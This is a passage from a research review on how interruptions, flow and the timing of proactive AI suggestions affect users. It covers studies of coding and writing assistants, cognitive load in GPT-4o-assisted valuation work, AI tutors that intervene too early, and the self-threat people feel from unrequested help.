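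Workers in the field study said that refocusing after an interruption was hard. One told Mark and colleagues that he sometimes forgot what he had been testing and tested it again. This is the same kind of mistake that students made in the UNRAVEL experiment, but here it wasted real work. The field study did not measure how long refocusing took.

### From one alert to half an hour away

Iqbal and Horvitz, in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (2007), used software to log 2,267 hours of activity on the computers of 27 Microsoft employees over two weeks, to study what happens after a computer alert. The software recorded each email or instant message alert and which windows people used before and after it.

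The employees received an average of 4.3 email alerts and 3.2 instant-message alerts per hour. The software could not detect why someone switched windows, so Iqbal and Horvitz assumed that an alert had caused any switch made within 15 seconds of it. By this rule, people responded immediately to 41 percent of email alerts and 71 percent of instant-message alerts.

They then stayed away much longer than one message required. They took an average of nine and a half minutes to return to any of the programs they had left after switching to email, and eight minutes after switching to an instant message. While away, they opened emails at about seven times their usual rate, which suggests that a single alert often led them to start clearing their inbox.

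Iqbal and Horvitz distinguished going back to a program from resuming a task. They counted a task as resumed only once the person had spent more than 15 seconds on it without moving on. When people responded to an alert immediately, resuming their task took a further 16.5 minutes on average for email and 11 minutes for instant messages. In this period they switched windows about three times as often as before the alert. After 27 percent of alerts, people took more than two hours to resume work in the window they had just been using.

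For email, the two periods add up to about 26 minutes, but this total includes other work, some of it useful, so it does not clearly support the popular claim about refocusing. An employee who sees an alert, answers three customers and then returns to a spreadsheet has not wasted all of that time. The study also had no comparison group with the alerts turned off, so it cannot show how long people would have kept working without them.

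People took significantly longer to return to a window when other windows covered more than three-quarters of it than when it was mostly visible. The visible window may have reminded them of the task, as several of them believed. People may also keep their most important work in view, and would have returned to it sooner anyway. If the reminder matters, an assistant's message in a corner of the screen should do less harm than the same message in a panel that hides the document.

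### Interruptions that people cause themselves

People also interrupt themselves. In the fieldwork, self-interruptions made up 52 percent of all interruptions according to the 2005 paper, and 44 percent according to the later analysis of 36 workers. Most often people left their desk, and next most often they checked or used a different document on the computer. In the Gallup interview, Mark described closing her office door to spend three free hours on a paper about this study, then using them up on small chores.

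Some self-interruptions may help. An analyst in the study said he kept thinking about a difficult problem in the background after putting it aside. But self-interruptions do not seem to be shorter than other interruptions. Mark and colleagues found that people took an average of 29 minutes to return to a task after interrupting themselves and under 23 minutes after other interruptions, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

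People also interrupt themselves, which makes it harder to measure how much an assistant's message disrupts their work. Suppose the programmer gets a message at 10:40 and returns to her bug at 11:00. If she would have stopped for coffee at 10:45 anyway, the message caused her to lose much less than 20 minutes. Everyone Iqbal and Horvitz interviewed said they habitually checked their email without waiting for an alert. Studies that attribute all the time away from a task after an alert to the alert therefore overstate its effect.

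However, the two kinds of break differ because people who interrupt themselves can choose a moment when they are stuck or have just finished something. Iqbal and Horvitz found signs of this in employees who did not respond to an alert right away. These employees finished paragraphs at a faster rate than usual before switching to their email, as if tidying up before they left.

### How interruptions affect flow

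Csikszentmihalyi developed the idea of flow in the 1970s from interviews with people such as rock climbers, chess players and surgeons. He argued that flow tends to arise when a person knows what to do next, can see immediately whether it worked, and faces a challenge that matches her skill. She becomes anxious if the task is too hard and bored if it is too easy. In flow she stops thinking about herself, often loses track of time, and finds the activity worth doing for its own sake.

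Of the proposed conditions for flow, the match between challenge and skill has received the most attention, but *The challenge–skill balance and antecedents of flow*, a meta-analysis of 28 studies, states that it is unclear whether this match is the main condition. Assistants can upset the match without interrupting anyone. If an editor keeps proposing the next ten lines of code, the programmer may never have to stop working, but the remaining work may be too easy to absorb her.

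Researchers usually measure flow with a questionnaire after the activity. People typically rate how far they agree that they were concentrating fully, felt in control or knew what they wanted to achieve. This leaves the activity undisturbed, but people have to sum up a whole session from memory. Csikszentmihalyi and his colleagues also used *experience sampling*, in which people carry a pager that beeps at random moments and, at each beep, write down what they are doing and how they feel. People report the experience while it is fresh, but the beep interrupts them and disturbs the state the method is meant to record.

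In one sense, interruptions end flow by definition, since a person who turns to read a message is no longer absorbed in her task. But we need evidence to know whether she was in flow before the message and how soon she returns to it.

In Conard and Marsh's study, all three groups agreed about equally that they had been "in the zone" while doing the puzzle, averaging 4.1, 4.0 and 3.9 out of 5. Students interrupted four times found it harder to get back into the flow than students interrupted once, but on average they still tended to disagree that it was difficult. This suggests that people can recover flow fairly quickly, at least on an engaging puzzle. The evidence is weak because the students rated the whole session at the end. A student who lost her concentration for two minutes after each interruption could still truthfully say that she had been in the zone.

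Programmers often name interruptions as one of the main obstacles to flow. These complaints deserve some weight, since programmers have to keep far more in mind than someone doing a jigsaw. But in *The Impact of Interruptions on Different Types of Flow* (2024), Ritonummi, Kotlarsky and colleagues point out that research has focused on individuals, while software development is highly collaborative. A question that interrupts a developer's concentration may also start a conversation that absorbs both people.

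### Does flow lead to better work?

Harris, Allen and colleagues (2021), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the relationship between flow states*, combined the results of 22 studies of sport and computer games and found that people who reported more flow also tended to perform better. They conclude that the evidence cannot show which causes which. A tennis player may win because she is in flow, get into flow because she is winning, or do both because she slept well and has practiced a lot. If success produces flow rather than the reverse, protecting flow would not make anyone more successful.

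Office work also differs from tennis, where a player sees the score after every point and playing well is the whole aim. A programmer can spend an absorbing hour rewriting a function that has nothing to do with the crash she is trying to fix. If an assistant points this out, it ends her flow but helps her reach her goal.

The jigsaw experiment gives another reason to doubt that reported flow is a sensitive measure of progress. Interrupted students took five or six minutes longer than the others, about a quarter of the time an undisturbed session took, but reported almost the same flow. An assistant could therefore slow users down while leaving them feeling absorbed.

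The stronger argument for protecting flow is therefore that people enjoy being absorbed in their work. That is reason enough not to interrupt them over something trivial, but it would be a poor reason for an assistant to keep quiet about a flaw in the programmer's customer database.

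## How much does the timing of a suggestion matter?

When people can choose when to read a message, they often finish their current paragraph first. An assistant could also wait for a *breakpoint*, a boundary between two steps of a task, where an interruption should do less harm, but it would need to be able to recognize one.

### How researchers find breakpoints

In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey found breakpoints by asking people to mark them. They made screen recordings of three tasks: correcting a document, summarizing a short news video, and finding a professor's publication on the web. They showed the recordings twice to 25 people, who noted the large steps on the first viewing and the small ones on the second. Opening an email program, for example, was a large step, and typing the password was a small step within it. The viewers agreed with one another 60 to 80 percent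 of the time.

Adamczyk and Bailey predicted that the best moments to interrupt would fall between steps that most viewers had marked, and the worst in the middle of steps that few had marked. They reasoned that if many people see the same boundary, the person doing the task probably experiences one there too. But viewers see only the screen. A programmer who has just saved a file may look finished while she is still working out what the next function should do.

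Pupil size is a more direct sign of mental workload. Pupils widen slightly as people think harder, so an eye tracker can follow workload from moment to moment. In 2005, Bailey, Shamsi Iqbal and two colleagues compared pupil recordings with models of task steps. Workload fell at the boundaries between steps, and fell further between large steps than between small ones. Pupils also react to light, and most people don't work in front of an eye tracker, so this method is better suited to checking where breakpoints are than to timing an everyday assistant's suggestions.

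### Interrupting at the best and worst moments

Adamczyk and Bailey then tested their predictions on 16 students. Each student did every task four times with different materials: once without interruption, and once each with an interruption at the predicted best, the predicted worst and a random moment. An experimenter watched the student's screen from another computer and sent the interruptions by hand. Each interruption filled the screen with a paragraph of news, and the student had to choose a headline for it immediately.

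| Task | Predicted best moment | Predicted worst moment |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a document | Just after a correction | During a correction |
| Summarizing a video | After writing the summary, before saving it | While the video was playing |
| Finding a publication | After copying the reference, before saving it | While searching the list of publications |

Students reported less annoyance, frustration and time pressure after interruptions at the best moments than at the worst. They also rated the interrupting program as 43 percent more respectful of their work. The paper's introduction describes a 56 percent reduction in annoyance from the worst moment to the best, but its results section describes a 56 percent rise from the best to the worst, which would make the reduction only about 36 percent. The results section also reports frustration and time pressure as rises from the best moment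 to the worst, so the smaller reduction is probably correct.

The comparison with random moments matters more to a designer, because an assistant that ignores timing will interrupt at all sorts of moments, not just the worst ones. Annoyance was 43 percent higher at random moments than at the best ones, but with only 16 students this difference was not statistically reliable. One of the worst moments was also unusually bad, because the full-screen message hid the video while the narration kept playing, and many students turned down the sound so they could read.

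In Adamczyk and Bailey's study, timing had no detectable effect on how long tasks took or on the delay before people resumed them. But the software recorded events only to the nearest second, which is too coarse to measure a delay that often lasts a second or two. In a 2005 follow-up, Iqbal and Bailey used mental workload to choose when to interrupt. People resumed their task sooner and were less annoyed when interrupted at a moment of low workload. Good timing therefore seems to save a little time and reduce annoyance.

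### After a commit or after a refusal

In these experiments, the researchers knew the task in advance and could model its steps. A coding assistant has no such model, so it has to rely on events in the editor. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) tested three such events with professional developers doing their normal work. They added a feature called ProAIDE to a JetBrains code editor. After these events, it showed a small notice offering code quality suggestions, which the developer could open, dismiss or ignore.

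Fifteen developers completed the five-day study, and the software recorded 229 notices:

- **After a commit**, when a developer records a finished set of changes in the project's history, ProAIDE offered to review them. Developers opened 52 percent of these 155 notices.
- **After an ambiguous request** to the editor's AI assistant, it offered guidance and suggestions. Developers opened 46 percent of these 35 notices and dismissed 23 percent.
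- **After a declined edit**, when a developer had just turned down a change proposed by the AI, it offered an explanation or an alternative. Developers opened 31 percent of these 39 notices and dismissed 62 percent.

Kuo and colleagues attribute the pattern to timing. A developer who has just made a commit has reached a clear breakpoint and may be ready to look back over the code, while one who declines an edit is usually still in the middle of the task. Opening rates stayed fairly stable over the five days, so novelty alone probably doesn't explain the interest in reviews after commits.

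But the content of the notices changed along with their timing. A developer who has just rejected the AI's work has reason to doubt its next suggestion and might dismiss it even at an ideal breakpoint. One participant said that the offers after declined edits felt "like advertisement". The notice also appeared in the corner of the window after a commit but near the cursor after the other two events. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would have to make the same offer at different moments. Developers left nearly half of the notices unopened even after commits, and only 27 percent of participants rated the assistant's suggestions as reliable.

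The paper's abstract also reports that "well-timed" suggestions took 45 seconds to interpret, compared with 101 seconds for suggestions that developers had requested. These figures don't compare good timing with bad, because the 45-second figure covers unrequested suggestions after all three events, including the unpopular offers after declined edits. It also covers only the 33 suggestions that developers accepted or copied, so it excludes the time they spent on useless ones.

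The suggestions also differed in kind. Examples that the developer had to adapt made up 42 percent of the requested suggestions but only 15 percent of the unrequested ones, which were mostly ready-made changes. Adapting an example takes longer than approving a finished change. Developers may also ask for help mainly with their harder problems, so the 56-second difference is weak evidence about the effect of timing.

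### Faster help and more disruption

Controlled experiments can show more clearly whether unrequested suggestions help. In *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), 65 students programmed for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with a proactive one. The proactive assistant showed its suggestions in the chat panel as one-line summaries that students could expand. It made a suggestion when a student had been idle for five seconds, provided at least 20 seconds had passed since its last one. It also made a suggestion immediately when a student ran the program and got an error.

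Different groups of students tried different versions of the proactive assistant:

| Version | Gain in test cases passed, compared with ordinary chat | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 18% | 90% |
| Suggestions with a preview of the changed code | 12% | 80% |
| More frequent suggestions | 12% | 47% |

Students were still productive with the frequent version, but they liked it much less, calling it "distracting" and "annoying". Similarly, interrupted people in the email experiment worked faster but felt more stressed. A company that measured only completed work would have seen little reason to change the frequent version.

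The drop in preference may not be due to timing alone. The frequent version waited five seconds between suggestions instead of 20, but it also showed five suggestions at a time instead of three, and Chen and colleagues removed the instructions that guided what it suggested. Students may have disliked the number or quality of the suggestions more than their timing.

The productivity gains may also have come from the proactive assistant's access to the student's code, which the ordinary chat assistant lacked. One student called ordinary chat "pretty useless" for this reason. A fairer comparison would give both assistants the code and let only one make unprompted suggestions.

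*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller benefit and a clearer cost. In the study, 18 computer science students wrote three small programs, each with a different version of an assistant called Codellaborator. One version responded only to requests. Another also sent messages and edited the code unprompted. The third did the same, but also had a cursor that showed where it was working and could attach conversations to particular lines of code.

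Students took an average of 34.5 seconds to interpret each response from the version that waited for requests, and about 20 and 19 seconds with the two proactive versions. They finished the programs no sooner with the proactive versions, partly because they had more responses to interpret. By the paper's counts, students interpreted 175 responses from the version that waited, and 364 and 314 from the proactive ones. At the average times above, that comes to about 5.6 minutes of interpretation per student with the version that waited, and 6.7 and 5.4 minutes with the proactive ones.

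Students also felt more disrupted by the proactive versions. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated disruption at 1.6 with the version that waited for requests, 4.6 with the plain proactive version and 3.8 with the one with a visible cursor. According to the paper's abstract, the cursor and the attached conversations reduced disruption, but the difference between 4.6 and 3.8 was not statistically reliable.

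Pu and colleagues recorded what students did after 398 unrequested actions by the assistant. Students used 53 percent of them and ignored or failed to notice 35 percent. The other 12 percent were disruptions, in which a student stopped to look at what the assistant had done, found it unhelpful, and dismissed or reversed it. Students responded most often after pasting or changing several lines of code (73 percent), writing a comment (69 percent) or running the program (67 percent).

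Messages sent at task boundaries weren't always effective. When students finished a block of code, such as a loop, they ignored about half of the assistant's messages. Many of these messages only acknowledged the finished block and asked whether the student needed more help, so they contained little worth reading even though they were well timed.

The kind of work mattered as well. The paper reports that writing new code accounted for 18 of the 55 disruptions, more than any other activity, but this was no more than its share, because it also accounted for 38 percent of all exchanges with the assistant. Debugging was disrupted much less often, with only four disruptions in 26 percent of the exchanges. The other 33 disruptions came while students were doing other things, mainly reading code, planning or tidying up, which made up only about 35 percent of the exchanges. That fits the idea that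 suggestions are most disruptive when people are thinking about something that isn't on the screen, but the numbers are small.

### Waiting about a second

Code completion works on a much shorter timescale. The editor suggests the next piece of code as the programmer types, and the suggestion may be out of date within a second. In *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) tested three ways of timing these suggestions over two months. They offered their tool to 25 researchers and developers, nine of whom used it enough to be included in the results.

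At first, the tool made a suggestion after every keystroke. In the second phase, it waited for a fixed pause of between 0.6 and 1.4 seconds, depending on the day. In the third, it adjusted the delay once a minute:

delay = base delay × (1 − *K* × *S*)

The base delay was 1.1 seconds while developers were writing code and 1.3 seconds while they were debugging, when they pause longer between keystrokes. *S* depends on how many suggestions the developer accepted in the previous minute, from −1 for none to +1 for all, and *K* limits how far the delay can move from the base. For writing code, *K* is 0.273, so the delay could range from 0.8 seconds for a developer who accepted everything to 1.4 seconds for one who accepted nothing. The delay never changed by more than a tenth of a second at a time.

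| Timing | Suggestions | Accepted | Rejections for each acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every keystroke | 5,460 | 4.9% | 19.4 |
| Fixed delay | 1,225 | 15.4% | 5.5 |
| Adaptive delay | 1,032 | 18.6% | 4.4 |

Most of the improvement came from the fixed delay. The adaptive delay added about three percentage points, which was barely statistically significant. The significance test treated every suggestion as independent, although the same nine people produced all the data. A designer could probably get most of the benefit from a fixed one-second wait.

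Al Awad and colleagues also counted "blind" rejections, in which a developer dismissed a suggestion within 0.3 seconds, presumably without reading it. These fell from 8.3 percent of all suggestions to 0.3 percent. (The abstract gives the second figure as 0.36 percent, which is the share of rejections, not of suggestions.) Blind rejections explain little of the rise in acceptance. Even with all 453 of them removed from the first phase, developers accepted only 5.3 percent of the remaining suggestions. The delay may have improved the suggestions, because a tool that waits until a word is finished has more text to work from than one that predicts after each letter.

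The phases also ran one after another, and most of the developers had not used an AI assistant inside their editor before, so they may have accepted more suggestions later because they had got used to the tool. Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of progress, since people sometimes accept code and then rewrite it. The study gives good reason to stop making suggestions after every keystroke, but it doesn't show that anyone finished their work sooner.

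### Does the pattern hold for writing?

Correcting a document and searching the web, two of the tasks in Adamczyk and Bailey's experiment, had fairly clear steps, but composing a text has fewer. A writer who has finished a sentence may still be halfway through an argument, and a word processor has no equivalent of a code commit.

Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, let 16 employees of a large software company decide when help should arrive. For one week, participants wrote whatever they liked in an editor where they could design AI "partners", such as one to look for missing evidence or another to challenge the argument. They chose which events should prompt each partner: a five-second pause, the end of a sentence, or a selected passage. They also described when its help would be useful, such as when a claim had no supporting example.

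Each of these events triggered a check in which a language model used the text and the last 15 seconds of typing to determine whether any partner should offer help. If so, a small tag appeared beside the text and faded after 15 seconds unless the writer clicked on it.

Participants often ignored the tags to stay in the flow of writing, but still rated their satisfaction at 8.2 out of 10 on average, and their ratings rose over the week. They found the help less intrusive because it came as a small tag and then as a question rather than an instruction. But everyone used the same system, so the study cannot show whether help at these moments was better than help at random moments or on request. The results do suggest that help may not need perfect timing if people can ignore it without clicking anything.

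In *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026), an assistant offered help with creative writing after 20 seconds of inactivity. Participants felt they could be more expressive with it, and some said it helped them explore ideas when they were blocked. Most other measures, including workload, showed no reliable difference. Participants had more trouble with the timing than the researchers expected.

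Suggestions that appear directly in the text seem harder to ignore. Participants in *Reactive Writers* (2026) said their attention jumped to the AI's words as soon as they appeared. They stopped developing their own idea and began judging the AI's, which took less effort. One participant tried to type fast enough to keep the suggestions away.

A suggestion that appears during a pause in typing is riskier for a writer than for a programmer completing a routine line of code. The programmer may already know what she wants to type, and the suggestion saves her some keystrokes. A writer may have paused because she doesn't yet know what she thinks, and the suggestion can replace the thought she was forming.

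In writing, as in programming, the evidence broadly shows that timing affects how intrusive help feels, but the writing evidence is weaker on whether good timing improves the work. None of these three studies tested the same writing suggestion both at a breakpoint and mid-thought.

### Why idleness is a poor signal

Many assistants offer help when the user is inactive, because inactivity is easy to detect and they assume that a person who has stopped typing either has attention to spare or is stuck. Codellaborator took 30 seconds without any typing, cursor movement or selection as a sign of low mental workload and then offered help. Students told Pu and colleagues that when they were inactive for that long, they were usually working out a design or a problem, so their mental workload was often high.

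Zhang and colleagues make the same point about writing, where a pause can mean that someone is concentrating, has run out of ideas or is rereading the last paragraph. Keystrokes can't show whether someone is thinking hard or resting, though an eye tracker might. The person may also be reading a manual in another window or making coffee.

Making the assistant wait longer before offering help doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the programmer with the web shop stops typing for at least 30 seconds 20 times in a morning. She is stuck in five of these pauses and making progress in her head in the other 15. An assistant that offers help every time will interrupt her thinking three times out of four. If it waits two minutes instead, it avoids the shorter pauses, but the remaining ones may include her most concentrated thinking. She also has to wait longer for help when she is stuck.

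Even a person who is stuck may not want help yet. Participants in the Codellaborator study preferred to try solving a problem themselves before asking for help. An assistant that steps in after 30 seconds takes away that choice, and perhaps the satisfaction of finding the answer.

A pause is a reasonable cue for a suggestion that a person can take in at a glance or ignore, but a much worse one for a message that requires an answer or for an edit that changes the person's work. The popular versions of the assistant in *Need Help?* made suggestions after only five seconds of inactivity, but students saw a short summary in a side panel and could carry on without opening it. The one-second delay worked well for code completion, where the pause only had to show that the developer had stopped typing for a moment, not that she needed advice.

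Events that show what the person has just done are usually better cues. If the programmer runs her function with a blank phone number and it crashes again, she has finished an attempt and is waiting to see the result, and the assistant has a specific error to explain. That may be why Codellaborator's messages after a program run did well. But two of the students did not want help even then, because they feared it would introduce more errors and complicate their debugging.

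These cues are fairly simple. Bui and Evangelopoulos distinguish "scheduled" agents, which act at set times or after predefined events, from "situation-aware" agents, which would continuously assess a developer's situation and learn from their responses. They class four of the five coding products they reviewed as scheduled and the fifth as purely reactive. The offer of review after each commit, which had the highest opening rate in the JetBrains study, would also count as scheduled. A more sophisticated agent might do better, but it would have to improve on simply waiting for the developer to commit changes.

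## How does unrequested advice affect a user's work, learning and confidence?

Good timing can make a suggestion less disruptive, but it doesn't help when the advice comes inside a reply the user asked for. The user is already reading, so the disruption depends on how much more the advice gives them to read, sort and think about. This may harm the quality of their work, their learning or their confidence.

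### Intrinsic and extraneous load

John Sweller, an educational psychologist, developed cognitive load theory to explain why some teaching materials are harder to learn from than others. It starts from the fact that people can keep only a few things in mind at once. *Intrinsic load* is how much of this capacity the task itself takes up. It is high when a person has to consider several things together because none makes sense alone. To fix her crash, the programmer with the web shop has to consider together what the form sends when the phone number is blank, what her function expects, and what the database accepts.

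Extraneous load, the effort that comes from how information is presented, uses the same limited capacity but doesn't bring her closer to a working shop. If a tip about variable names interrupts the explanation, she has to remember the first part while she reads the tip.

Experts can handle more of both kinds of load. A programmer who has fixed many such bugs quickly recognizes a missing value and treats the three facts as one familiar pattern, which leaves more capacity to deal with clutter. But experts also need less explanation. Psychologists have found that guidance that helps beginners can become extraneous load and get in the way of people who already know the material. They call this the expertise reversal effect.

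### Valuing a company with GPT-4o

In *Precision Proactivity*, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied the theory to professional work. They paid 34 finance professionals $75 an hour to value a fictional tire manufacturer in merger talks. Participants had up to ten hours and could use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as much or as little as they liked.

The assistant's replies averaged 404 words, and the participants' prompts averaged 34. The average conversation had about 35 exchanges, so reading every reply would have meant reading about 14,000 words, which takes roughly an hour.

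The researchers divided the valuation into 101 subtasks, such as choosing a discount rate, and experts graded each participant's work on each subtask from 0 to 5. The researchers estimated mental load from the transcripts, because repeated questionnaires would have interrupted the work they wanted to study. They made three measurements:

- **Intrinsic load.** Experts rated some of the subtasks on seven features, such as how much judgment they required and how far they depended on other subtasks. An AI model helped estimate the rest. A subtask's intrinsic load was the sum of its seven ratings.
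- **Extraneous load.** The researchers labeled more than 8,500 passages in the transcripts with the subtask they concerned. Software then compared each prompt with its reply, using a map of how financial concepts relate to one another. A reply scored low if it dealt with the subtasks in the prompt and its additions connected to them. It scored high if it missed them or wandered off.
- **Use of AI content.** Software matched sentences in the assistant's replies with sentences in the final report.

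The main analysis covered 1,178 participant-subtask pairs. The table shows the average difference in grade when one measure was a standard deviation higher and the other two were the same.

| Measure | Difference in grade (0 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Use of AI content | +0.35 |
| Intrinsic load | −0.15 |
| Extraneous load | −0.47 |

By these figures, a participant one standard deviation above average in both use of AI content and extraneous load would score 0.12 points below average. Lepine and colleagues found no sign that using more AI content made extraneous load less harmful.

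They also compared three ways a conversation could lose focus. *Task switching* means moving to a subtask the user did not ask about. *Information sprawl* means introducing concepts far from the user's subtask. *Truncation* means leaving out something the user asked for, so that she has to ask again. Each standard deviation increase in task switching was associated with grades 0.27 points lower. The other two were not reliably linked to grades once the analysis included task switching.

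The researchers conclude that redirecting people does more harm than giving them a lot of information, which fits the research on memory. A user who follows the assistant to a new subtask has to suspend the old one and later remember where she left off, whereas a user given too much detail about one subtask can skim.

Participants who put several closely related subtasks in one prompt tended to get higher grades, but the same complexity in the assistant's replies made no difference. Complexity may be easier to handle when the user introduces it. But people who see how subtasks connect may also be better analysts.

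### Did the extra material lower the grades?

The experiment had no group that received shorter or more focused replies, so it cannot show that unfocused replies caused worse work. For example, an analyst who does not understand discount rates might ask vague questions, receive replies that guess at her meaning and bring in other subjects, and get a low grade. Her confusion could explain both the wandering conversation and the grade. The analysis adjusted for the difficulty of each subtask but treated that difficulty as the same for everyone.

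The measure of extraneous load also covers more than unrequested advice, since a reply that fails to answer the question scores high too. The count of task switches includes conversations that move back and forth between subtasks, which may be the user's doing. Cluttered prompts tended to produce slightly more cluttered replies, so users probably contributed to the clutter they had to read.

No one checked the load scores against how much effort participants felt they were making, either. The scores rise somewhat with standard measures of how hard a text is to read, with correlations mostly between 0.1 and 0.4. The link between extraneous load and lower grades held in all 86 versions of the calculation the researchers tried. The result therefore probably doesn't depend on one arbitrary setting, but that doesn't show that the scores measure mental effort.

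The participants also used GPT-4o, which is much less capable than the assistants of late 2026. Newer assistants may stay on topic better, or they may offer more unrequested advice.

The argument for the extra material depends on the first row of the table, which shows that people who used more AI content did better work. Some of that content was presumably information they had not thought to ask for. But the measure doesn't separate requested from unrequested content, so it can't show how much the unrequested part contributed.

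Lepine and colleagues report that less experienced professionals gained the most from each bit of AI content, but their figures conflict. A model of all participants supports the claim, but when they analyzed the two experience groups separately, the link between AI content and grades was slightly stronger in the more experienced group (0.36 compared with 0.28). The evidence on who suffered from clutter is more consistent. Extraneous load was associated with grades 0.61 points lower in the less experienced group and 0.22 points lower in the more experienced group, though the second figure was not statistically reliable.

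Cognitive load theory predicts this. Oddly, participants with more years in the profession got lower grades once the analysis controlled for their seniority, so years of experience may be a poor measure of skill at this task.

The researchers suggest that assistants answer the question first and list other topics as optional sections that the user can open. The programmer would see her two-line fix, followed by short headings for variable names and tests. The researchers did not test this design, but it removes nothing she might want.

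### Helping before the student is stuck

If the programmer only wants her shop to work, she benefits from getting the fix straight away. If she wants to get better at debugging, she may learn more by finding it herself. Education researchers call this the *assistance dilemma*. Help that comes too early can keep a learner from working through the problem herself, while help that comes too late leaves her stuck.

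In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined how AI models choose between waiting and stepping in. A small language model played the student and wrote out its reasoning on 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. Four other models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the teacher. The teacher saw the student's reasoning 50 characters (about eight words) at a time. After each piece, it could wait or send a message, but it could send only one message per problem. After receiving a message, the student carried on from that point.

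The teacher models sent a message on 90 percent of problems, after seeing an average of only 18 percent of the student's reasoning. GPT-5.2 sent one on 98 percent of the problems the student had solved without help. Results were similar when the researchers told the models to intervene only if truly necessary.

For comparison, 50 people recruited online taught the same simulated student on 30 of the brain teasers. Half of them saw the reasoning piece by piece, as the models had.

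| On the 30 brain teasers | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Sent a message | 94% | 74% |
| Reasoning seen before the message | 24% | 74% |
| Sent a message when the student would have succeeded alone | 72% | 37% |
| Messages that gave the full solution | 14% | 5% |
| Messages that came close to giving the solution | 45% | 30% |

On the brain teasers, only one in seven of the models' messages gave a complete solution, although nearly half came close. The paper's abstract therefore overstates this result in describing the models as tending to provide complete solutions. The people in the comparison were ordinary adults without teacher training, so the results don't show how good teachers help.

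The models' readiness to step in was also easier to defend on brain teasers than it looks. The student would have solved only six of the 30 alone, so a teacher who always stepped in would have given needed help four times out of five. Constant help is harder to defend in mathematics, where the student solved 70 percent of problems unaided.

The help did improve the student's immediate results. Across all three subjects, 25.5 percent of messages turned a wrong answer into a right one and 5.4 percent did the reverse. In another version of the test, the models were given the student's whole attempt, and whether it was correct, before deciding whether and where to step in. They then sent messages on 54 percent of problems, almost never when the student was right, and the share of harmful messages fell to 1.2 percent. The models therefore seem to have stepped in early in the original test partly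 because they didn't have the outcome of the attempt. An assistant watching someone write a function doesn't have it either. But people who saw the reasoning piece by piece waited, even though they didn't know the outcome.

Teo and colleagues tested for lasting benefits by giving the student new problems that required the same skills. Its success rate after receiving help was two percentage points lower in mathematics, four points lower in debugging and four points higher on brain teasers than when it had seen no earlier problem, but none of these differences was reliable. The researchers suggest that the messages were too specific to the original problem to help with others.

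Another explanation is that the test could not detect learning. The student also did no better on new problems after seeing its own unaided attempt at the old one. The student was a language model shown a record of an earlier exchange, and it could not practice, lose interest or come to rely on help. The study is good evidence that current models step in early, but weak evidence about how this affects human learners.

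### Learners who do not ask for help

*Should AI Ask First?* (2026), from the Technical University of Munich, summarizes an experiment there in which 81 people watched a 14-minute video about Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities in light of new evidence. One group had an AI mentor that only answered their questions, while the other group's mentor also started conversations.

This was a fairly considerate form of unrequested help. The mentor prompted the learner at natural boundaries, such as the start of a new chapter, and took account of how she had done on a test beforehand. If she had recently talked to the mentor, it waited before prompting her again.

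| | Mentor that waited | Mentor that began conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Average messages per learner | 2.89 | 10.51 |
| Learners who never used the mentor | 31.8% | 8.1% |

Learners with the proactive mentor also discussed more topics, attempted more answers and accepted more help. Both groups scored higher on a test after the video than before it, but neither group improved reliably more than the other. Learners with the proactive mentor felt they had less choice and control.

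More than three times as many messages made no measurable difference to learning. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm. The final test also came soon after the video, so it did not measure what people would remember a month later, or whether they would be better at learning without a mentor.

The argument for unrequested help is much stronger for some learners than others. Almost a third of those whose mentor waited to be asked never asked, so they got nothing from it. *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025) argues that help on request favors students who already have good digital skills and can judge what they don't understand. Someone who has misread Bayes' theorem and feels sure of her answer has no reason to ask. The paper also cites studies in which proactive guidance improved students' comprehension and the depth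 of their reasoning.

The Munich experiment shows that learners who would otherwise have stayed silent will often respond if the mentor speaks first. It is unclear whether they learn more as a result, because a gain among them might not show up in the average for the whole group.

### Help as a threat to confidence

Unrequested help can also affect how people see themselves. The programmer may wonder whether her work looks bad if a colleague looks at her screen and offers to help. Psychologists use the term *self-threat* for the sense that something endangers a person's positive view of herself.

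In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) tested whether help from AI has this effect. In their first experiment, 761 full-time workers in the United States imagined preparing a presentation for a client. Some read that they had asked for help and the helper had agreed in a friendly way. Others read that a message had popped up offering unrequested help. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague named Taylor. Participants then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence".

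The second experiment, with 571 workers, used a fictional AI add-on for PowerPoint. In one version, the add-on offered help and asked whether to proceed. In another, it had already drafted the presentation.

| Helper | Self-threat when requested | Self-threat when unrequested |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| ChatGPT | 2.37 | 2.70 |
| Add-on that asks before helping | 2.47 | 2.93 |
| Add-on that sends a finished draft | 2.47 | 2.84 |

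Unrequested help was more threatening than requested help in every case, but the increase was small for ChatGPT, at about 0.25 standard deviations, compared with about 0.8 for the colleague, Taylor. Unrequested help from ChatGPT was no more threatening than unrequested help from Taylor. The increases differed because people felt comfortable asking Taylor for help and less comfortable asking ChatGPT. Harari and Amir suggest that people who ask a colleague for help expect to return the favor, which makes the request feel fair, and that this doesn't apply to a machine.

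In the second experiment, asking for permission did not make the help less threatening. A question such as "Would you like me to proceed?" still implies that the person might need help, though developers often treat it as the polite alternative to acting at once.

Participants who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help, less likely to expect to use the tool again, and less convinced that it would make them productive. The researchers argue that self-threat causes this reluctance. However, they varied only whether the help was requested and measured the threat, so something else could explain part of the link. For example, a person who already dislikes AI might answer every question negatively.

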